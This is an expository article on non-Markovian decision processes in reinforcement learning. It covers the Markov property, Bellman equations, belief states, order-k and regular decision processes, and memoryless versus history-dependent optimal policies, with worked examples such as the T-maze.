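# When the Markov Assumption Fails: Defining, Detecting and Repairing Non-Markovian Decision Processes

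## The Markov property and why decision methods rely on it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make good sequences of decisions by repeatedly acting and observing how its surroundings respond. Most of its methods rely on the Markov assumption, named after the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov, that the current state contains all the information from the past that is relevant to what happens next. In practice, a sensor may miss some of that information, or a reward may depend on what happened an hour ago, and then the usual guarantees no longer hold.

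### The parts of a decision problem

The decision maker is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. They interact in discrete time steps. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and chooses an action aₜ; the environment returns a reward rₜ, which is a single number, and the next observation. In one example from Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the agent runs a bioreactor, a vat of nutrients and bacteria. It reads thermocouples and other sensors, it sets target temperatures and stirring rates, and its reward is the rate at which the vat produces the useful chemical. The history is the whole record up to the present:

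hₜ = (o₀, a₀, r₀, o₁, a₁, r₁, …, oₜ)

The agent's aim is a large return, meaning the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. At γ = 0.9 a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Separating the first reward from the rest of the return gives gₜ = rₜ + γgₜ₊₁, an identity that much of the theory depends on.

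A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. A history-dependent policy can use all of hₜ. A memoryless policy depends only on the current observation and applies the same rule at every step; when that observation is a full state, the policy is called stationary. A policy's value function gives the expected return from each state when the agent follows that policy: V(s) = E[gₜ | sₜ = s].

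### The property, and the model built on it

Let s stand for whatever description of the situation the agent works from. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, call such a description Markovian if, at every step,

Pr(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ) = Pr(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …, s₀, a₀)

The Markov property is a form of conditional independence. Given sₜ and aₜ, the next state and the reward are independent of everything earlier. A description is therefore Markovian if adding the complete log to the current state and action never improves the forecast of the next step. The environment can still be random, and the past can still strongly affect what happens next, as long as its whole influence passes through the present state.

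The equation covers the reward as well as the next state. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020) built a statistical test of the property in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*. They simplify the equation to a condition on the next state alone by assuming that the reward is a fixed function of the current state, the action and the next state, or that the analyst has included the reward in the next state. Without an assumption like these, a description can predict the next state perfectly and still fail to predict the reward.

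A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a decision problem whose states have the Markov property. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, specifies an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) for each next state, a reward r(s, a, s′) for each transition and a distribution over starting states. The objective also depends on a discount factor.

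Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot is a very small MDP. Its battery reads either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go back to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery runs it flat with some fixed probability, and the robot then has to be rescued, for a reward of −3. The entire model is a short table of probabilities and rewards, which don't depend on how the battery came to be low. A real battery would probably break the Markov assumption. A robot whose gauge dropped to "low" a minute ago has more charge left than one that has been searching on "low" for an hour, but a gauge with two readings shows "low" for both.

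### What the property secures: the Bellman equation

Take the definition of value for a stationary policy and split off the first reward. The expected return from s is then

V(s) = E[ rₜ + γ E[gₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁] | sₜ = s ]

The inner expectation is the return from the next step onward, given where the agent was, what it did and where it landed. By the Markov property, only where it landed matters, so the inner expectation is just V(sₜ₊₁). Written out as sums, the result is the Bellman equation:

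V(s) = ∑ₐ π(a | s) ∑ₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks a in s. If the property failed, the return from s′ could depend on the route by which the agent got there, and V(s′) would be the wrong number to plug in.

The Markov property turns a sum over endless futures into one linear equation per state. For γ below 1, these equations have exactly one solution. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) prove this by a contraction argument in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*. Applying the right-hand side to two different guesses at V shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its former size, because the right-hand side averages each guess over the possible next states and multiplies by γ. Repeating the operation therefore makes any starting guess converge to the true values.

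Grand-Clément works through a problem with three states. From the start state, the agent moves to either a good state or a bad state, then returns to the start. It receives a reward of 1 when it leaves the good state and 0 when it leaves the bad one. If the policy reaches the good state with probability q, solving three equations gives the start state a value of γq/(1 − γ²). With γ = 0.9, that value is about 3.79 for a policy that reaches the good state 80% of the time and about 0.95 for one that reaches it 20% of the time.

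An agent that does not know P can still use the equation by repeatedly adjusting its estimate of V(s) towards the reward it just received plus γ times its estimate for the next state. Allen and colleagues point out that the inputs to such an estimate also have a fixed size, which makes value functions easier to learn and reuse.

### What the property secures: policies without memory

The best achievable values satisfy a similar equation, with a maximum over actions in place of the policy's average:

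V⋆(s) = maxₐ ∑ₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV⋆(s′) ]

A stationary policy that always takes a maximising action attains these values. Less obviously, no policy with memory can do better. Grand-Clément's proof of this is short enough to give here.

A policy that uses the entire history cannot achieve a higher expected return than V⋆ of its starting state. If the policy takes one action from state sₜ and then receives V⋆(sₜ₊₁) as a final reward, its expected total is a weighted average of the bracketed quantities above, one for each action. An average cannot exceed the largest of them, which is V⋆(sₜ). The same bound holds if the policy takes two steps before the final reward, or three, or any larger number. Discounting shrinks the final reward towards zero as the number of steps grows, so in the limit the bound applies to the policy's whole expected return. The argument needs the Markov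 property only to ensure that the probabilities of the next state, given sₜ and the action, do not depend on what came before, so knowing the history cannot improve the policy's odds.

The optimal policy does not need randomness either, since a single action always attains the maximum. Grand-Clément's version of the theorem covers finitely many states and actions with discounted rewards. Shi and colleagues extend it to states in a general vector space, with finitely many actions and bounded rewards. They credit the discrete case to Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook.

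Being able to ignore history-dependent policies makes the search for a good policy much smaller. A problem with 10 states and 2 actions has 1,024 deterministic stationary policies, and a computer could try them all. A deterministic history-dependent policy for the same problem must name an action for every possible history, and after ten steps there are already about 100 trillion histories. When the Markov property fails, ignoring history-dependent policies is no longer justified. Shi and colleagues note that these policies *may* then achieve larger values. Whether they do, and by how much, depends on the problem.

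### A property of the description

Whether an environment is Markov depends on how its state is defined. Sutton and Barto call the property "a restriction not on the decision process, but on the state". In their chapter, the state of a robot arm consists of joint angles and velocities. If the velocities are removed from the state, the arm itself doesn't change, but the agent can no longer tell whether it is rising or falling without using earlier angles.

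The full history hₜ is always a Markovian description. It already contains every earlier observation, action and reward, so conditioning on the past as well adds no information. Agents built on large language models typically treat the full interaction history as their state, according to *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026).

But histories grow at every step and almost never repeat. Hutter notes in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) that this rules out any learning method that relies on counting visits to each state, because each count stays at one. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) gives the example of a combination lock, a task in which the agent must get a sequence of H actions right. The number of states grows as the number of actions raised to the power H if the state is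 the agent's action history, but only in proportion to H if the state is its position in the lock. With two actions and twenty steps, that is roughly a million states compared with about twenty.

So the agent needs a summary of history, called an agent state. In the chatbot example of *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the summary records details such as the user's intent and the entities mentioned so far, and the chatbot updates it at each turn and chooses its reply from it alone. A summary updated from new data in this way is Markovian if any two histories with the same summary also have the same forecast, for every action, of the next observation and reward. Such a summary may be the last few observations (in an order-k MDP) or the state of a small finite automaton (in a regular decision process). It is hard to know whether a summary has left out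 anything relevant. *Dense Process Supervision* replaces a search agent's raw history with a store of extracted facts and proves that the store preserves the Markov property and the optimal policy, but the proof assumes that the store is sufficient, which a practitioner would want to check.

### Hidden states and beliefs

Often a Markovian state exists but the agent cannot see it. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) models this case. It consists of an MDP over hidden states and an observation function Φ(o | s), the probability of observing o when the hidden state is s. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which observations and states correspond one to one.

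The observations of a POMDP are generally not Markovian, and Shi and colleagues use a causal diagram to explain why. Yesterday's observation carries information about yesterday's hidden state, which influences today's hidden state and, through it, tomorrow's observation. Today's observation does not block this path because it is not on it. Including more past observations does not block the path either, so they argue that no fixed window of observations restores the Markov property. They assume that influences along different paths do not cancel out, and their conclusion does not hold for every POMDP.

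What does restore the property is the belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states given the history: bₜ(s) = Pr(sₜ = s | hₜ). The agent updates it by Bayes' rule. After action aₜ and observation oₜ₊₁,

bₜ₊₁(s′) ∝ Φ(oₜ₊₁ | s′) ∑ₛ P(s′ | s, aₜ) bₜ(s)

The sum pushes the old belief forward through the dynamics, the factor Φ reweights it by how likely the new observation is in each hidden state, and a final rescaling makes the probabilities add to 1. If rewards give more information about the hidden state, they are treated as part of the observation. The belief has one entry per hidden state, however long the history gets. Sinha and Mahajan, in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024), class it as an information state, a summary from which the agent can predict both its expected reward and the summary's own next value. Any such summary has its own Bellman-type equation,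 so the theory of MDPs applies with beliefs in place of states. To compute the belief, however, the agent must know the hidden states, their dynamics and Φ. In the learning problems that Allen and colleagues study, it knows none of these.

### The T-maze

The T-maze is a small test problem that shows the failure clearly. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) credits it to Bakker (2001). The agent starts on a square that is blue or red with equal probability. It walks down a corridor that looks the same in either case, then must turn up or down at a junction. The correct turn is up after blue and down after red. The payoffs vary between papers. In the simplest scheme, which *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024) describes, a correct turn earns 1 and everything else earns 0.

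The hidden state is the agent's position together with the location of the goal, and it is Markovian. The observations are not. For an agent that walks to the junction whatever the colour,

Pr(r = 1 | junction, up) = 1/2

Pr(r = 1 | junction, up, start was blue) = 1

Pr(r = 1 | junction, up, start was red) = 0

The Markov property would hold only if the three numbers were equal. An agent that tracks its belief avoids this problem because the first square reveals where the goal is and no later observation changes that belief. If the colour were misleading one time in five, the agent would arrive at the turn with a belief of 0.8 in one goal and 0.2 in the other, and would choose its turn based on that belief.

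When the corridor is longer than one square, the observations violate the Markov property in another way. All corridor squares look alike, so whether the next observation will be "corridor" or "junction" depends on how far the agent has already walked. This violation does not hurt the agent's performance, because the right action in the corridor is always to keep going. An agent that remembers only the starting colour, alongside its current observation, makes the correct turn every time, even though this description is still not strictly Markovian.

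## How history dependence arises, and the models that describe it

In the T-maze, the right action at the junction depends on a fact that was shown at the first step and is missing from the current observation. In real systems, such gaps usually come from limited sensors, delayed signals, noise that is correlated over time, an oversimplified state, or unmeasured changes in the environment. Depending on the cause, the agent may need to remember only one extra reading, or no fixed number of readings may be enough.

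### Missing variables: a point mass seen by position only

Sensors often measure only part of the state. In the three-dimensional navigation example of *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the agent perceives only what is in its field of view, while the full state includes the position and velocity of everything around it. Velocities are especially easy to miss because a single snapshot doesn't contain them.

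Consider a puck that slides along a line without friction. Its state is its position xₜ and velocity vₜ, and the agent's action aₜ is a push that changes the velocity:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + vₜ

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + aₜ

Position and velocity together are Markovian. Now suppose the sensor reports only the position. The last two positions give the velocity one step ago, vₜ₋₁ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁, and the push since then added aₜ₋₁. Putting the two together gives

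xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₁

Everything on the right is in the agent's log, so two positions and the action between them restore the Markov property.

Two positions alone are not enough to predict the next one. If the puck was at 3 and is now at 5, it will move to 8 if the last push was +1 and to 6 if it was −1. A longer list of positions doesn't help either. An older push can be calculated from three positions, since xₜ − 2xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₋₂ = aₜ₋₂, but the latest push first affects xₜ₊₁, which is the position the agent wants to predict. The only exception is a policy so regular that its latest push can be inferred from the positions.

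This result depends on the order in which the simulator updates velocity and position. If it updates the velocity first and then moves the puck at the new velocity, the equation becomes xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁ + aₜ. The last term is now the current action, which a Markovian description is always allowed to use, so two positions are enough. Anyone who plans to stack two position readings as a state should check this order first.

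### Delays

With a delayed sensor, the agent has taken actions whose effects it can't see yet. Lee, Kim and Han (2026), in *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback*, trace such delays to sensing, actuation and communication. If the delay is n steps, the agent at time t sees sₜ₋ₙ, and the following description is Markovian:

(sₜ₋ₙ, aₜ₋ₙ, …, aₜ₋₁)

When observations arrive n steps late, a Markovian description of the agent's situation consists of the last state it saw and the n actions it has taken since. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that anything older is redundant because the underlying states are Markovian. The same description works if observations arrive immediately but actions take effect late. If both are late, the two delays add up.

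The number of possible descriptions is the number of states times the number of actions to the power n, where n is the delay in steps. For a rover with 10 states and 4 commands, that is 10,240 descriptions at a delay of 5 steps and about 10.5 million at a delay of 10. In a deterministic environment, the last state seen and the actions since then determine the present state exactly, so Lee and colleagues can merge the descriptions until there are no more of them than original states. They also assume that each reward arrives with the delayed state it belongs to. A reward that arrived earlier could give the agent information about the current state.

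When delays vary, as they usually do over a network, the description needs at least as many recent actions as the largest possible combined delay, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020). It also needs the current delays, which indicate how old the agent's observation is. Constant delays carry no information and can be dropped.

### Noise that persists

A thermometer that reads two degrees too high now will probably still read too high a minute from now. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, models this kind of error with first-order autoregressive noise, abbreviated AR(1). The sensor reports the true value plus an error zₜ, which follows

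zₜ = αzₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where εₜ is a fresh random disturbance and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old error carries over. With α = 0.9, an error of 2 degrees has an expected value of 1.8 degrees at the next step. The true state and the current error together are Markovian, but the sensor reports only their sum. Earlier readings help the agent separate the two.

Mysore notes that independent noise can also break the Markov property. Suppose a tank stays at a constant but unknown temperature. The average of a hundred noisy readings estimates that temperature ten times as precisely as a single reading does. The earlier readings therefore improve the forecast of the next one beyond what the latest reading alone allows.

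### Merged states

Designers and learning algorithms often merge states to make a problem smaller. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the resulting process depends in general on the history and not only on the merged state.

*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives an example with five states. From state 1, action a leads to state 2a and action b leads to state 2b. Suppose a designer merges 2a and 2b into one state. Taking action a from the merged state then leads to state 3 with a reward of 0 if the agent arrived by a, and to state 4 with a reward of 1 if it arrived by b. The next state and the reward now depend on the previous action, even though the original problem was Markovian and deterministic.

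Remembering one action repairs that example. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) gives a four-state example in which no fixed amount of memory is enough. An agent that enters the merged pair of states can repeat one action any number of times without leaving. The result of the other action depends on which of the two states the agent is in, and that depends on where it was before it entered the pair. If it repeated the first action N times, the information it needs is N + 1 steps old.

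Merging is safe under a condition called lumpability, which *The Critical Horizon* (2026) credits to Kemeny and Snell (1960). Any two states that the designer merges must have the same probability of moving to each of the merged states. In a decision problem, this must hold for every action, and for the reward as well as the next state. A designer can always satisfy the condition by merging less, but this leaves more states in the model.

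### Dynamics that change through an unobserved variable

Suppose, for example, that a delivery robot slips on 10% of its moves when the floor is dry and 50% when it is wet, but has no moisture sensor. If it initially assigns equal probability to the two conditions and then slips three times in a row, its estimated probability that the floor is wet rises to 99%, and its estimated probability of slipping on the next move is about 50%. If it instead makes three moves without slipping, the estimated probability of a slip on the next move is about 16%, even if the robot's position and next action are the same in both cases.

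Choi, Yeung and Zhang call this kind of model a hidden-mode MDP, a name cited in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026). Each mode (here wet or dry) has its own transition probabilities, and the mode occasionally changes according to a Markov chain. Adding the mode to the state would make the description Markovian, but to an agent that can't see the mode, the environment's rules seem to change without warning.

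### Failures in observations, dynamics and reward

In all of these cases a Markovian state exists, but the agent's observations leave part of it out. Mysore uses "Markov violation" only for this kind of failure and assumes that the underlying dynamics remain Markovian.

The dynamics can also depend on history. Lenaers and van Otterlo (2021), in *Regular Decision Processes for Grid Worlds*, describe a 3×3 grid in which the agent always knows its square. Moving east from the bottom-centre square normally succeeds with probability 1, but the probability drops to 0.1 if the agent has just come east from the bottom-left square. The designer defined the state as the agent's square alone, so the history dependence does not come from a missing sensor.

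In the third kind of failure, the reward depends on history. Lenaers and van Otterlo's robotic waiter earns money only after guests have ordered, received their food and paid, in that order. A process with Markovian dynamics and a history-dependent reward is an NMRDP.

Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning non-Markovian Decision-Making from State-only Sequences*, have an example in which the motion is simple and only the objective needs memory. A vehicle moves forward at constant speed and chooses how far to move sideways at each step, so its next position depends only on its current position and its action. For the passengers' comfort, its path has to follow a cubic curve. The correct sideways step then depends on the slope and bend of the path so far, which the current position doesn't contain. Four points determine a cubic, and at equal spacing the next one is

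yₜ₊₁ = 4yₜ − 6yₜ₋₁ + 4yₜ₋₂ − yₜ₋₃

The vehicle therefore needs its last four positions to stay on the curve.

The line between the first two kinds of failure depends on what counts as the state. Adding one bit to the grid's state, "just came east from the bottom-left", makes its dynamics Markovian, and the original description then looks like it was missing a variable. Qin and colleagues therefore argue that it is usually enough to treat the transitions as Markovian and let only the reward depend on history. This is sound once someone has found the right bit, but finding it may take most of the effort. The distinction also matters for repairs, because a moisture sensor would solve the delivery robot's problem, whereas the agent in the grid has to remember its route.

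### The general model

A non-Markovian decision process (NMDP) makes no assumption about which parts of the past matter. As in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, it consists of a set of observations, a set of actions, a reward that may depend on the whole history, and a probability for each next observation:

p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

Ronca, Licks and De Giacomo, in *Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes*, combine the observation and the reward into a single function D(o, r | h, a). They work with episodes that are certain to end, so they can leave out discounting. The best achievable values then satisfy a Bellman equation with histories in place of states:

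V⋆(h) = maxₐ ∑ₒ,ᵣ D(o, r | h, a) [ r + V⋆(haor) ]

Here haor is the history h extended by the action a, observation o and reward r. In principle, the theory of MDPs still applies, with one equation for every history.

Modelling dependence on the full history is difficult because there are so many possible histories. With 4 possible observations and 2 actions, and ignoring rewards, there are 4¹⁰ · 2⁹ histories that end at the tenth observation, or about 537 million. Specifying the probabilities of the eleventh observation takes three numbers for each history and each action, or 3.2 billion in total. If only the last two observations and the action between them mattered, there would be 4 · 2 · 4 = 32 cases and 192 numbers.

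### Fixed windows: the order-k MDP

The simplest restriction is a time limit on memory. In an order-k MDP, the next observation and reward depend on the history only through the last k observations and the actions taken with them:

p(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | hₜ, aₜ) = p(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ₋ₖ₊₁, aₜ₋ₖ₊₁, …, oₜ, aₜ)

An ordinary MDP has order 1. When only the puck's position is observed, the process has order 2. A sensor with a fixed delay of n steps gives a process of order n + 1, because a window of n + 1 steps contains the n most recent actions.

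Shi and colleagues prove that treating a long enough window as the state makes the process an ordinary MDP, and that some policy using only the window is then optimal among all history-dependent policies. Choosing the window length k is difficult, and they developed a test that uses logged data to do it. The process still violates the Markov assumption if the window is too short, but too long a window makes the learned policy noisy. In the example with 4 observations and 2 actions, each extra step multiplies the number of possible windows by 8, from 32 at k = 2 to 16,384 at k = 5.

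A window can also store unnecessary observations. For a delayed sensor, it holds every observation from the last n + 1 steps, although only the newest observation and the actions are needed.

### Why hidden states usually defeat a window

Shi and colleagues' argument that no window of observations makes a POMDP Markovian depends on one path in their causal diagram, which connects an old observation to the next one:

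oₜ₋₁ ← sₜ₋₁ → sₜ → sₜ₊₁ → oₜ₊₁

where s is the hidden state. The argument uses d-separation, a rule for reading conditional independence off a diagram of causes: two variables are independent, given what the agent knows, if the known variables block every path between them. The observations in between are only side branches of this path, so no window of them blocks it.

An open path permits dependence but doesn't guarantee it, so the argument also assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only where the diagram requires them to be. The puck violates this assumption because it is a POMDP, with position and velocity as its hidden state, yet it has order 2. Two exact positions and a push determine the hidden state, so older readings add no information. With a noisy position sensor, this exception disappears because every earlier reading improves the velocity estimate.

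A process with no finite order may still need only a short window in practice. Suppose the delivery robot's floor switches between wet and dry with probability 0.05 at each step. The correlation between the floor's condition now and its condition 20 steps ago is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Slips from long ago therefore carry some information about the floor's current condition, but very little.

### Finite automata: the regular decision process

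Some facts don't fade, like the starting colour in the T-maze. A regular decision process (RDP) keeps such facts in a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of internal states and a rule for moving between them. Brafman and De Giacomo introduced the class in 2019. In the version that Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, use, an RDP has four parts:

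- a finite set Q of automaton states
- a starting state q₀
- an update table δ(q, a, o), which gives the next automaton state after action a and observation o
- an emission table e(q, a), which gives the probability of each observation when the agent takes action a in automaton state q

Rewards count as part of the observation. At each step the agent picks an action, the environment draws an observation from the emission table, and the automaton moves to the state given by the update table. The agent doesn't see q, but the updates are deterministic, so anyone who has the tables can work out q from the history.

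Murjani and Patel's own T-maze needs only three automaton states: "start", "the cue was left" and "the cue was right". The first observation moves the automaton from "start" to one of the two cue states, where it stays. While the agent waits, every observation is a fair coin flip between left and right. When the agent runs to the end of the corridor, the observation is the original cue.

The automaton holds the cue however long the agent waits, because nothing in the update table erases it. A window of length k fails once the agent has waited k steps. Two histories that begin with opposite cues and continue with the same k coin flips have identical windows, but they lead to opposite forecasts of what the agent will observe if it runs. Similarly, no window is long enough for the merged pair of Allen, Parikh and colleagues, but an automaton that tracks the four original states is enough, provided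 the agent starts outside the pair.

Lenaers and van Otterlo specify their RDPs in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, such as "the waiter serves the guests after they order". Software turns each formula into an automaton. Combining the automata with the original states gives an ordinary MDP, which standard algorithms can solve. Lenaers and van Otterlo warn that this MDP does not necessarily scale well. If a waiter has 10 tables and each table has either not ordered, ordered or received its food, the automata need 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combined states.

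### When finitely many classes of histories suffice

An automaton sorts histories into classes and keeps only the class. To preserve all information about the future, it must group two histories together only if, for every sequence of later actions, each sequence of later observations and rewards has the same probability after both. A process is an RDP exactly when there are finitely many such classes, since the automaton can then have one state for each.

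Ronca and colleagues express this with a Markov abstraction, a map α from histories to a finite set of states. Their condition is that

α(h₁) = α(h₂) implies D(· | h₁, a) = D(· | h₂, a) for every action a

Histories that share a state must have the same forecast for the next step, as with any Markovian summary. The abstraction α must also be updatable, meaning that the next state depends only on the current state and the new action, observation and reward. Suppose the first observation is "left" or "right" and has no effect until the third step. Both histories then have the same forecast for the second step, so without updatability α could merge them, and an agent that kept only the merged state would lack the information it needs to forecast the third. Ronca and colleagues rely on updatability when they build an automaton from α.

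When both conditions hold, the abstraction's states form an MDP that the agent can solve instead of the original problem. A policy whose value is within ε of the optimal value in that MDP is also within ε of the optimal value in the NMDP.

Ronca and colleagues prove that if the agent in a POMDP can reach only finitely many belief states, the map from histories to beliefs is a Markov abstraction. The original T-maze meets this condition because, after the first square, the agent is certain of the state and only its position changes.

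Noisy evidence that keeps arriving usually creates infinitely many classes of histories for the agent to distinguish. Suppose the agent never sees the starting colour, but a lamp flashes at every step and shows the correct colour 80% of the time. Each blue flash multiplies the odds in favour of blue by 4, and each red flash divides them by 4. After d more blue flashes than red, the odds are 4ᵈ to 1. Every value of d gives a different forecast for the next flash and therefore needs its own class, so if the agent can wait indefinitely, no finite automaton reproduces the process exactly. A counter that stops at 5 in either direction would still do well, since the odds there are already 1,024 to 1.

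### What each model can express

With finitely many observations and actions, each class of models here is a special case of the next. Every order-k MDP is an RDP whose automaton states are its windows, plus a few extra states for the first steps. Every RDP is a POMDP whose hidden state is the automaton state together with the latest observation, which is why Murjani and Patel place RDPs between MDPs and POMDPs. Every POMDP is an NMDP, because its history determines the belief and the belief determines the forecast. For each class, the table below gives an example that it covers but the class in the row above does not.

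| Model | What the next step depends on, besides the action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | The current observation | A puck with visible position and velocity |
| Order-k MDP | The last k observations and the actions between them | The same puck seen by position only |
| RDP | The state of a finite automaton | A cue from any number of steps ago |
| POMDP with finitely many hidden states | The belief over hidden states | A lamp that is right 80% of the time |
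| NMDP | The whole history | A bell that rings on every prime-numbered step |

The bell that rings at prime-numbered steps needs the model in the last row. A machine with finitely many hidden states can produce a ringing pattern with certainty only if the pattern eventually repeats, and the pattern of prime numbers never does.

A smaller class of models can be the better choice. Lenaers and van Otterlo point out that POMDPs are generally much harder computationally than MDPs, and that it is difficult to decide what the hidden states should be. For a robot that has to remember whether a door was locked this morning, a two-state automaton is exact and easy to inspect.

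### Building an NMDP from an MDP

Researchers who want to test how well an algorithm handles history often hide part of an MDP's state. Wang and Li (2025), in *Constructing Non-Markovian Decision Process via History Aggregator*, object that this can also make the task harder, because the agent may have no way to recover what is hidden. Their alternative, the history aggregator, replaces each state with a function of the history so far. They call an aggregator reversible if the agent can reconstruct the original state from the sequence of replacements. With a reversible aggregator, the best achievable return is the same as in the original MDP, and an agent that earns less is failing to use the history.

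The simplest example is a running sum. The agent sees s′ₜ = s₀ + s₁ + … + sₜ and recovers the true state by subtraction, sₜ = s′ₜ − s′ₜ₋₁, so it needs two consecutive observations. Wang and Li prove that taking running sums of a first-order Markov chain gives a second-order chain, and that repeating the operation n times on an MDP makes its transitions depend on the last n + 1 observations. The puck's position is also a running sum, in this case of its velocities, but the sum stops at vₜ₋₁, so the agent also needs the last push to work out the current velocity vₜ.

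Observing differences instead of states has a more drastic effect. If the agent sees only sₜ − sₜ₋₁ after the first step, it must add up every observation since the start to recover the state. The transitions then depend on the entire history, although the agent can store all it needs as a single running total.

Wang and Li set the construction in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. One map turns any NMDP into an MDP by treating whole histories as states, and another treats any MDP as an NMDP whose transitions don't depend on the earlier history. They present the result as an equivalence between the two categories. But applying both maps to a finite MDP produces one with infinitely many states, one for each history, so the result is best read as showing that neither map loses information about the transitions. The theorem therefore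 doesn't help find a small state.

Wang and Li also trained agents on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and swinging up a pendulum (Pendulum), altered by up to five rounds of sums or differences. They compared PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, with a version that has a recurrent memory. Average reward generally fell as the number of rounds rose, and the version with memory did better when the dependence was more complex. They trained each combination only three times. Repeated summing can also make the observations very large, which makes learning harder for a neural network with or without memory, so part of the decline may not be due to history dependence.

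## What an optimal policy looks like when history matters

When observations are not Markovian, some deterministic history-dependent policy is still optimal. Depending on the problem, the best memoryless policy may match it, lose half of the achievable reward or lose nearly all of it, and it may have to randomize its actions.

### One bit of memory in the T-maze

In the T-maze with a reward of 1 for a correct turn and 0 for everything else, a memoryless agent turns up at the junction with the same probability p whichever colour it saw at the start. Its expected reward is

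½ · p + ½ · (1 − p) = ½

whatever p is. An agent that stores the starting colour, which takes one bit, earns 1. With R equally likely cues, each calling for a different turn, a memoryless agent earns 1/R and a perfect one needs log₂ R bits.

Trained agents come close to this minimum. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026), agents learned to copy an expert in such a maze. The successful agents carried between 1.0 and 1.5 bits down the corridor for a one-bit cue, and exactly 2 bits for a two-bit cue. Remembering the cue was harder in long corridors. At lengths of 40 to 80 squares, only three to six of the eight training runs in each setting succeeded without extra help.

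Memory also affects what is worth doing before the junction. *More Than Irrational* (2025) uses a variant in which the agent must detour to see the cue. An agent with perfect memory looked once and went straight to the right goal. One with a 40% chance of losing its memory learned to look for longer, and one with a 70% chance learned to go back and check again. An agent with no memory skipped the detour and guessed, because it could not have used what it saw.

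A clock can sometimes replace memory. Suppose the agent can waste a step by walking into a wall, and its policy may depend on the time as well as the observation. It leaves a blue square at once but wastes one step on a red square, so it reaches the junction one step later after red. It can then choose its turn by the time of arrival and earn 1. A strictly memoryless policy has no clock, but some papers allow one, which can make their results look better.

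### Two states that look alike

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, describe a problem in which two hidden states produce the same observation. The version here uses rewards of ±1.

| Hidden state | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Earn +1, move to state 2 | Earn −1, stay in state 1 |
| 2 | Earn −1, stay in state 2 | Earn +1, move to state 1 |

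A memoryless agent has only one decision to make, the probability p of choosing A. If it starts in state 1 with a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are:

- always B: −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10
- always A: 1 − 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = −8
- a fair coin at every step: 0
- alternating A, B, A, B, …: 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10

Always choosing A wins once, then loses at every later step because the agent stays in state 2. Choosing by coin flip wins half the time in either state. Alternating wins at every step, which is the best that even an agent that sees the hidden state can do.

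To alternate, the agent only needs to remember its last action. Action A always leaves the environment in state 2 and action B always leaves it in state 1, so the agent can infer the hidden state from that action. An agent that doesn't know its starting state earns −1 at most once. If it begins with A in state 2, it earns −1 and then +1 on every later step, for a return of 8.

Singh and colleagues conclude that a random memoryless policy can be arbitrarily better than every deterministic one, and arbitrarily worse than the best policy with access to the hidden state. They make the gaps arbitrarily large by multiplying all the rewards by a constant, which would enlarge any gap. But the gaps are large even without this scaling. In the long run, the best fixed action earns −1 per step, flipping a coin earns 0 and alternating earns +1, and no policy can do worse than −1 or better than +1.

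### Why randomness helps

The coin helps because a memoryless agent has to use the same rule every time it sees the same observation. In the two-state problem, solving the Bellman equations for the hidden states gives the return from state 1 as

V(1) = 10(2p − 1)(1 − 1.8p)

This is a curve in p that peaks between 0 and 1. In the T-maze, the agent uses its junction rule only once, so its expected reward is a straight line in p. A straight line is highest at an end (or, as here, flat), so randomness can't help. Randomness also can't help in any problem with a fixed number of steps if the policy can use a clock. The policy then has a separate rule for each step, and the expected return is linear in each rule, so some deterministic policy is at least as good as any random one.

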